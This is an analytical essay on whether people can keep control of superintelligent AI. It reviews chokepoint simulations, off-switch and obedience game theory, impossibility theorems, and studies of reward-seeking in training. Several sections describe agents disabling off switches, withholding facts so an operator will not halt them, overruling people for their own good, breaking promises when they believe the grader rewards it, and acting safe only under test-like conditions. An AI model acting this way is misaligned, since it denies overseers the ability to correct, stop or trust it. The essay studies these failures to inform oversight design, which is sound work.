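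The argument about knowledge is that even a superintelligence would lack knowledge that only an experiment can provide. Archimedes was perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the results of experiments that nobody had yet performed. In drug discovery, chemists need days or weeks to synthesise a molecule, and clinical trials take years. More intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test, but it does not make the test faster. The argument about power is that institutions can put chokepoints between knowing how to do something and being able to do it.

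Both arguments are about speed. Luuk acknowledges that a catastrophe could also arrive by slower routes, which the list leaves out. Anyone who hopes to keep control indefinitely has to worry about those too.

### The ceiling on the advantage of intelligence

Luuk then calculates how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. Suppose that an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* would prove productive if tested. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability *r*. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

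π(*β*) = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If every test takes the same time, the more intelligent agent's speed-up is the ratio of the two chances, π(*β*high) / π(*β*low). For agents with *β* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.1, it depends on *r* as follows:

| Productive fraction *r* | Chance at *β* = 0.9 | Chance at *β* = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
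| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

When every hypothesis is productive, intelligence makes no difference. As productive hypotheses get rarer, random picks become nearly worthless and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 0.9/0.1 = 9. Luuk concludes that this ceiling depends only on the two agents, not on the task's difficulty.

The algebra is right, but the ceiling is low only if the weaker agent is good at picking promising hypotheses. If that agent's *β* is 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000. The claim about difficulty also assumes that *β* is the same on easy and hard problems, but people presumably get worse at picking promising hypotheses as problems get harder. In a field where human researchers succeed mostly by luck, the ceiling could be enormous. Nobody has measured *β* for people or for a superintelligence, so the formula doesn't show that a superintelligence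 would be only nine times as fast as people.

### What the chokepoints did in the simulation

To test these ideas, Luuk simulated agents searching through 100 hypotheses on what biologists call an NK fitness landscape. Accepting a hypothesis changes the agent's overall score by an amount that depends on which others it has accepted. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and the pool includes many that never change the score. At each step, the agent uses the bias *β* to pick a hypothesis, spends the time needed to test it, and keeps it if the score rises. Luuk measured how long each agent took to achieve all the gains available to it.

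Each combination of five intelligence levels and six settings had 100 runs. In the first two settings the agent began with 70% of the hypotheses confirmed, and in the other four with 10%. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Two settings, one digital and one physical, had chokepoints at the 10 hypotheses that the most others depended on. To represent the wait for authorisation, testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one.

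| Setting | Time at *β* = 0.1 | Time at *β* = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two rows are relevant to fast takeoff, the idea that AI might become overwhelmingly capable within days. Adding useless hypotheses raised the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, mostly because the ordinary agent wasted more time. The superintelligent agent (Luuk's term for the one with *β* = 0.9) took about as long as before. A large advantage over people therefore does not necessarily mean rapid progress. In the physical setting, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units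 of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

In the digital setting, chokepoints slowed the superintelligent agent by a factor of about 4.9 and the ordinary one by only 1.6. Because agents considered the resources each test required, the superintelligent one quickly tested the hypotheses that needed few resources and then had to wait at the chokepoints. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on useless tests, so waiting slowed it less. Luuk infers that chokepoints work best against the most capable agents.

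Chokepoints added about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's, so they delayed the ordinary agent more in absolute terms. Any fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter job, so a larger proportional slowdown for the superintelligent agent doesn't show that gates get stronger as agents get more capable. The superintelligent agent also still finished 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. The 41 units are a real benefit, though, to an overseer who needs a certain amount of time to notice a problem and respond.

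More importantly, agents in the simulation can't go around a chokepoint and can only wait for it to open. The results are therefore not evidence for or against Yampolskiy's claim that a more capable agent would find a way past it. The simulated chokepoints also never deny access, and agents at every level of intelligence ended with roughly the same gains, some later than others. For lasting control, real chokepoints are more useful than the simulated ones because they can deny access, but less useful because real agents can cheat. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of the model's consequences, not a model of deployed AI systems.

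### Ways around a limit

Some critics of control through limited power think that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that lets an agent gain critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk concedes that if they are right, this kind of control is ultimately futile and only alignment can help. But superintelligence alone doesn't guarantee success. The agent would have to locate the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders responded. How hard this is depends on the system. That seems right about any one system at any one time, but indefinite control requires it to stay true of every critical system while the agents keep improving.

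Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that access to powerful AI often favours defenders, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attack. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, and they called for urgent action to tilt it towards defenders.

An agent might also talk people into giving it power. Luuk proposes designing institutions so that persuading one person isn't enough. Two people with separate duties must both approve a critical action and confirm it through a channel that the agent can't use. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest. They point out that subjects in some tests of AI persuasion had nothing to lose, and that in others they could lose no more than a £20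 bonus, which went to charity.

But an agent may not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests. The grid operator approves the storm plan because similar plans have worked well before. Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person can judge the plan independently. If both people rely on the same printout, the agent can mislead them both at once. Separating duties therefore protects well against an agent that must bribe or charm an official, but much less against one whose advice everyone has good reason to follow.

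Speed is a particular problem in purely digital settings, where an agent can run its experiments in seconds and in parallel. Luuk grants this exception. In the simulation, the superintelligent agent finished in 10.5 units in the digital setting and 979 in the physical one. Some digital actions, such as machine-speed financial transfers, may be complete before anyone can respond. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", which means making critical digital actions depend on something software can't do alone, such as turning a physical key. For the storm planner, this would mean having a person at each of the most important breakers. That would be slow, but the operator's two hours might well be enough if she chose the breakers carefully.

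An agent might also not need experiments if, as Bostrom thought, a superintelligence can infer a great deal from little evidence or even by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but the prediction became knowledge only when they detected it in 2012. This is a reasonable definition of knowledge, but an agent that acts on a correct theory benefits from it even if no one has confirmed it. Luuk's better reply is that an agent with all the knowledge it needs must still get the power to use it.

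### Limits on the system itself

Going by the simulation alone, limiting an agent's intelligence is the better way to slow it down. Lowering *β* from 0.9 to 0.1 made the search take 8.6 times as long in the digital setting and 8.9 times as long in the physical one, while adding chokepoints made it take 4.9 and 1.9 times as long. Luuk acknowledges this but argues that in a fast takeoff, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system increases it, and that in a slow takeoff, there is also time for limits on power and knowledge to work. Limiting intelligence would also leave *KC* and *C* unchanged, so a stupid agent with access to the breakers could still black out the city.

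He also relies on Bostrom's objection that stunting makes a system much less useful and, if taken far enough, leaves some other system to set off the intelligence explosion. But stunting includes limits on information, so Luuk's own proposal to withhold critical knowledge is a form of it and has a similar drawback. The storm planner can't plan well without a detailed map of the grid, which is also what an attacker would most like to have. Limits on power are usually easier to fit to the task, because a system that only has to print a plan loses little usefulness if it can do nothing else.

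Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose removing agency from AI systems while keeping their intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of the uncertainty in its answers. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research, and as a guardrail that assesses an AI agent's proposed actions. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

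The guardrail might offer a way out of Yampolskiy's regress, in which every machine that controls another needs a controller of its own. A system with no goals would have no motive to side with the agent it was assessing, even if it were just as capable. But this depends on whether developers can build such a capable system without goals, which the proposal gives reasons to attempt but does not demonstrate. Users could also undo the restriction by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out its answers, because the person and the system together would act as an agent. Overseers would still have to control what people did with the answers.

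Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, would restrict a system's scope and autonomy. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) called for systems that greatly exceed people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, while working within limits and in the service of humanity. These resemble the narrow tools Yampolskiy recommends, though Yampolskiy wants to ban everything broader. A narrow system has fewer ways to gain power, but some narrow fields are themselves dangerous. A system that is superhuman only at designing proteins might design toxins as easily as medicines, so it would still need limits on who could use it and what they could make.

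### The incentive to remove the limits

All these proposals are vulnerable to competition from less restricted systems. Luuk lists the commercial incentive to erode approval gates among the obstacles to his recommendations, but his simulation doesn't include competitive races. Its figures still suggest that the incentive might grow with capability. In the digital setting, removing the chokepoints would speed up an ordinary agent 1.6 times and a superintelligent one 4.9 times. Gates therefore look most effective against the most capable agents, but the owners of those agents would also gain the most by removing them.

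Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces mostly to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, overtook the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets fail, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation, which stopped companies in industries such as steamboats and meatpacking from competing by cutting spending on safety.

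They also give social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to its maker, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of a recommendation algorithm are much harder to trace, and neither markets nor regulators have done much to restrain the companies responsible. Removing an approval gate is probably more like the social media case than the car crash. The company saves time on every job, and usually nothing goes wrong, so it has little reason to put the gate back.

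## The case for shaping what the capable agent wants

An approval gate protects the grid operator only when the storm planner proposes something she would reject. If the planner wanted exactly what she wants, the gate would delay its plans without preventing anything. Some researchers therefore think that people need constraints only against an agent that wants something else, and that it is better to work on the agent's goals.

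Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of general AI, point out that designers can choose a machine's goals, an advantage most people lack when they face a stronger party. A prison guard has to deal with whatever aims his prisoners arrive with, whereas a machine has no goals until it is given some. This is a good reply to Yampolskiy's claim that whoever is more intelligent will be in control, because greater intelligence makes an agent better at pursuing its goals, and one of those goals could be to leave the final decision to people. But somebody has to give it that goal. In a November 2026 lecture, reported by Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*, Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

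### What it might want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines to play *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff. The payoff is whatever the person values, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to work it out from what she says and does. A storm planner of this kind would begin unsure how much a dialysis clinic matters compared with a shopping centre, instead of having a fixed instruction to maximise the number of customers with power. It would watch which of the two the operator reconnects first, and ask her when the answer would change its plan. Russell expects such a machine to accept correction, because a correction gives it information about the payoff it is trying to raise.

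In August 2025, Hinton proposed instead that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts toward her infant, so that it would still care about people after it became much more intelligent than they are. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this. He expected the care to last because a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her child, since the child might then come to harm. A superintelligence that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring, whereas one that was merely confined would have reason to look for a way out. But an agent that protects its goals would protect them just as well if they were slightly wrong.

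The proposals also differ on who has the final say. Russell's machine defers to the person because it is unsure what they want. A mother pays close attention to her baby's crying, but she decides whether the baby goes to the doctor.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2016) shows when the kind of machine Russell describes would let a person switch it off. It starts from his remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective while it's off.

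In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human allows the action only if *U* is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with all the negative values replaced by 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

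Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might turn out either good or bad. Put informally, if the human stops the robot, the action must have been bad for her, and the robot wanted to avoid bad actions anyway. The result wouldn't hold for a switch that lightning sometimes trips, because lightning strikes good and bad actions alike.

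The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. If the robot is certain about *U*, it learns nothing by waiting and Δ is 0. If the human also makes mistakes, Δ can become negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if an autonomous car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. That seems right for the car, but it is less comforting as a model of superintelligence, with people in the toddler's position.

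### What happens as the agent gets better

A simple version of the game shows how quickly the incentive to defer can disappear. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and that the human misjudges it with probability *q*, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If the robot defers, the human allows a good action with probability 1 − *q* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *q*. Deferring is therefore worth

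10*p*(1 − *q*) − 10(1 − *p*)*q* = 10(*p* − *q*).

For a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad, deferring pays only while *q* is below 1 − *p*.

| Chance *p* that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
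| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Since 1 − *p* is the robot's chance of being wrong, the robot defers only as long as the human makes fewer mistakes than it does. An agent that outgrows its overseer will eventually stop deferring, even if nothing is wrong with its goals. Deference that rests on uncertainty therefore weakens as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people need it most.

Higher stakes delay this but don't prevent it. If a bad action costs 100 instead of 10, a robot with *p* = 0.95 will defer to a human who errs up to about 34% of the time. At *p* = 0.995, the limit is back to about 5%. It also helps if people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human like this, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They find that

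Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value, and *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's uncertainty, σ², multiplied by a rough measure of the human's good sense. The second is the value that would be lost if her overrides were random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

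Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but past a certain point it also reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a small version of the trade-off between control and innovation, in which the constraint is on the robot's beliefs.

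A defender of assistance games can fairly reply that people will always know some things better than the machine, above all what they want. The operator may be very bad at judging whether step 600 will work but still know best whether a clinic matters more than a shopping centre. But the machine can also learn her priorities from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the off switch isn't a robot's only source of information, the robot might disable it, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

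The machine may also know facts that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything the machine sees, and finds that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose the planner's sensors show that the line at step 600 is about to fail, while the operator's screen shows it working. If the planner asked her, she would reasonably halt the plan, so it would serve her goals better by not asking.

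### Obedience against value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person. The robot doesn't know what she values, but it learns from her orders and can choose whether to follow each one. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by following every order, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

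"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that the best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it ends up following her orders only when they are the best orders she could have given. She then gets her way whenever she is right, but the robot would have done those things without her, and she loses every disagreement.

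This changes if the robot's model of her is wrong. In simulations where the robot's model was missing some of the features she cared about, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest having the robot obey its first several orders regardless and check how often it would have chosen the same actions by its own reasoning. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey.

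"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime because designers make mistakes. Checking for gaps in the robot's model of what people want is useful, but the robot runs this check on itself, and it can only catch a gap that shows up in the early orders. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if programmers specify the possible goals incorrectly, a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command, so the safeguard may fail when it is needed.

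### Deference for its own sake

An agent might instead defer because deferring is one of its goals, whether or not it expects to learn anything. People have a good reason to want this because they are uncertain about the agent as well as the action, and the off-switch game leaves out their uncertainty about the agent.

Suppose the planner is right 95% of the time and the operator errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so deference costs her 1.5. But suppose there is also a probability *r* that the planner's goals are faulty, in which case its favourite action always does harm. Acting then costs her 10, while deferring costs only 2 on average, because she stops four bad actions out of five. Deference is worth having if

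8*r* > 1.5(1 − *r*),

which is true when *r* is above about 16%. If a faulty planner's action would cost 1,000 instead of 10, *r* has to be only about 0.2%. (This assumes that she catches a faulty planner as often as she catches an honest mistake, which is optimistic if the planner is able to mislead her.) She can't leave this calculation to the planner, because a planner with faulty goals would assess the harm by those same goals. It therefore makes sense for her to want a planner that defers even when it is sure she is wrong.

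Such an agent is harder to build than to describe. An obvious method is to add a bonus *b* to the agent's payoff whenever it leaves the decision to the human. In the simple game, the agent then defers if *b* is greater than 10(*p* + *q* − 1), which is 1.5 for the planner just described. But the bonus has to exceed whatever the agent could gain by overruling the human, and that gain grows with the stakes. A bonus for asking also gives the agent a reason to ask needlessly, and a bonus for being switched off gives it a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening the human.

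Nate Soares and colleagues tried to avoid these incentives in 2015 by balancing the payoffs so that the agent gains nothing either way. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent won't fight for control of the switch, but it won't protect the switch either, and it has no particular reason to build one into its successor. An agent that waits for the operator's decision but chooses what she sees beforehand isn't really deferring to her, because it can still influence what she decides.

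Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, treat payoffs as part of the oversight system's design. At each step, an agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the agent has asked. They prove that if the agent's and human's payoffs are linked in a particular way, and asking is a burden to the agent, then a change towards more autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. Designers have to set the payoffs so that these conditions hold.

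In one of their tests, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated human didn't know the agent's destination and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The pair still learned to cross without touching it, because the agent asked for help near the lava and went ahead alone elsewhere. So an overseer much less capable overall can be worth deferring to if she knows one thing the agent doesn't. The example offers less hope for cases where the agent already knows everything she does.

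### What training makes models seek

All these proposals assume that designers can give an agent the goals they choose. Developers of current AI models shape goals indirectly, by choosing a training signal. In reinforcement learning, for example, an automated grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

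*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law, which served as a control because the model had little reason to care about it. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If a model cares mainly about the grader, the two copies should write different code, each in the style it believes the grader prefers.

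They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It mostly identified the right one, though it did poorly with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other authority. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. This suggests that training had made the model more interested in its grader specifically, not just more responsive to authorities in general.

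The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
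|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because the late checkpoint was capable of keeping its promises and mostly did so when it thought the grader cared. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. Deference learned in this way would presumably last only as long as the model believed somebody was scoring it.

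This is one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and released models also go through safety training. The result may not generalize to other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents heavily before the method worked reliably. Still, the null result is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

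Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. If a developer divides 1,000 rounds of training evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100 rounds of practice, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can get all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick gets at most 10 rounds, while the habit can still get all 1,000.

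If the prediction is right, it will be harder to get both innovation and good motives from the same training. Developers vary the training so that the model can handle problems nobody prepared it for, but that variety would also favour caring about the score.

But developers can also choose what to reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data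 was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

These results show that training can make a model behave as if it wanted the right things in a wide range of situations, but they don't show why it behaves that way. A model that wants to please its grader would also do well on a benchmark of good behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues argue that training such a model to be good may only teach it more about what graders like. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports something similar on a small scale, in controlled experiments where some models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. It would be useful to run the contrastive test on a model trained for corrigibility and see whether it still accepts correction once it believes its grader dislikes its doing so.

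### Care without control

Suppose training works, and people build an agent that really cares about them. The operator tells it to stop at step 600, but it is sure, correctly, that stopping would cut power to a hospital. If it carries on, it does her a great service, but she doesn't control it. Yampolskiy's remark that humanity can be protected or respected, but not both, fits this agent. It doesn't fit every agent that cares, because another could warn her that the hospital will lose power, make sure she has understood, and then stop.

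An agent can sometimes overrule a person and still be under human control. The operator might tell the planner in advance to ignore any order she gives in the first minute of an alarm, because she knows that she panics. When it ignores her, it is following her earlier, more considered decision, and she can cancel the arrangement later. Similarly, the car that won't let a toddler switch it off is still under control because the toddler's parents can stop it. If a superintelligence decided by itself to treat all people like the toddler, nobody would have the parents' power to stop it.

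Having little control over a more capable agent may not matter if the agent cares about people. An infant has very little control over its mother and is usually much better off for having her. If people could be certain that an agent cared about them and would continue to, many might reasonably accept a similar arrangement. But from the outside, an agent that overrules people for their own good looks much like one that overrules them for some other purpose and explains itself well. If people give up the final say and the agent turns out to be the second kind, they can't correct the mistake.

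## Whether impossibility theorems settle the matter

People could give up the final say more safely if they could prove in advance that an agent would never harm them. Several writers argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible, and some conclude that control is impossible too. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and most of the theorems cited against control are about guarantees that must cover every possible case.

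### Deciding whether a program is harmful

The best-known result builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) showed that a perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either.

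Suppose a detector could always determine, in finite time, whether running a given program would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then harms people if *T* stops. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*, so checking it with the detector would solve the halting problem.

The proof assumes that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language contains an explicit harmful instruction. Ordinary computers come close to meeting the first condition, so the difficulty has little to do with superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

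The theorem also applies only to a controller that must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, so it doesn't rule out a controller that blocks any program it can't show to be harmless. In the proof, all harm comes from one known instruction, so a monitor that refused to carry out that instruction would prevent the harm without predicting anything. Real harms aren't identified in advance like this, but recognising them is a different problem from the halting problem.

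Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates catching unsafe programs from clearing safe ones. In his model, an AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule forbids some action, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program, but no method can clear every safe program. One of his examples searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when he wrote. But the gatekeeper can refuse the program, and the grid operator would lose nothing, because a storm plan doesn't need to test conjectures about prime numbers.

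A gatekeeper can therefore do its job if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Some operating systems already work this way, admitting an extension to their core only if a verifier can prove it safe, though the verifier also rejects some safe extensions. When Pérez-Acle tried a very simple list on small models of machines, it never admitted an unsafe one, but the share of safe ones it admitted fell from 71.9% for machines with three states to 47.3% for machines with five. A better list would have admitted more, so these particular losses don't follow from the theorem.

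### Programs chosen for being checkable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas developers can choose which programs to build. If developers start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, they can build endlessly many systems without ever having to check an arbitrary program. In particular, they can build systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. A checker could then in principle try every input.

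Testing a system on every possible input is usually impractical. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so for 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, however the first system works inside. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that recognises bad outputs.

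They also warn that the guarantee can fail if the system runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because an agent that never finishes may never give the judge an output to check. They propose limiting the number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs as a solution. They argued that a system able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must use an unrestricted programming language and take in the state of the world. They may be right about the system, but its output can still be restricted. The storm planner can use any program to find its plan, while the plan is a list of 900 switching operations that is certain to end. The operator still has to work out what those operations will do to the grid, which is difficult for reasons other than the halting problem.

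In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues can certify only a fixed system. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. A checker might therefore certify one finite machine but not every finite machine which that machine could become. He also proves that no algorithm can tell in general, from a system's current certificate, whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does, and is therefore narrow, can have a lasting certificate.

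But a certificate doesn't have to last if people can demand a new one for each version. The system then has to wait while somebody checks each proposed change. This would slow its improvement, perhaps by a lot, and some harmless changes would never pass. A filter outside the system also keeps working however the system changes, provided that the system can't change the filter and always gives it something to check. The proof is a serious problem for the very ambitious plan of certifying a system once and then letting it rewrite itself freely.

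One of Pérez-Acle's results comes closer to Yampolskiy's rule that a controller must match what it controls. It shows that a checker that is always right about programs using up to *m* bits of memory needs at least roughly *m* bits itself. Otherwise someone could put a copy of the checker inside a program that runs the copy on itself and then does the opposite of its verdict. But the result is about memory rather than intelligence, and it assumes the checker has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time. A smaller checker can reject any program it doesn't understand, and computer scientists have shown that weak checkers can verify strong provers under suitable conditions.

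### Foreseeing the result without the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof by contradiction for his claim that only an equal could predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

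The proof works only if "predict" means predicting every decision, without help and in time to use the prediction. When only one move is legal, a novice can predict a chess champion's move without being as good a player. Someone with enough paper and patience could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and get every move right, but far too slowly to use the predictions in a game. The proof therefore leaves open whether people can predict the decisions they care about most, or predict them with a machine's help.

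Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, accepts the core of the argument. The principle is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. To build it, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. But as they made it stronger, they could be more confident that it would win.

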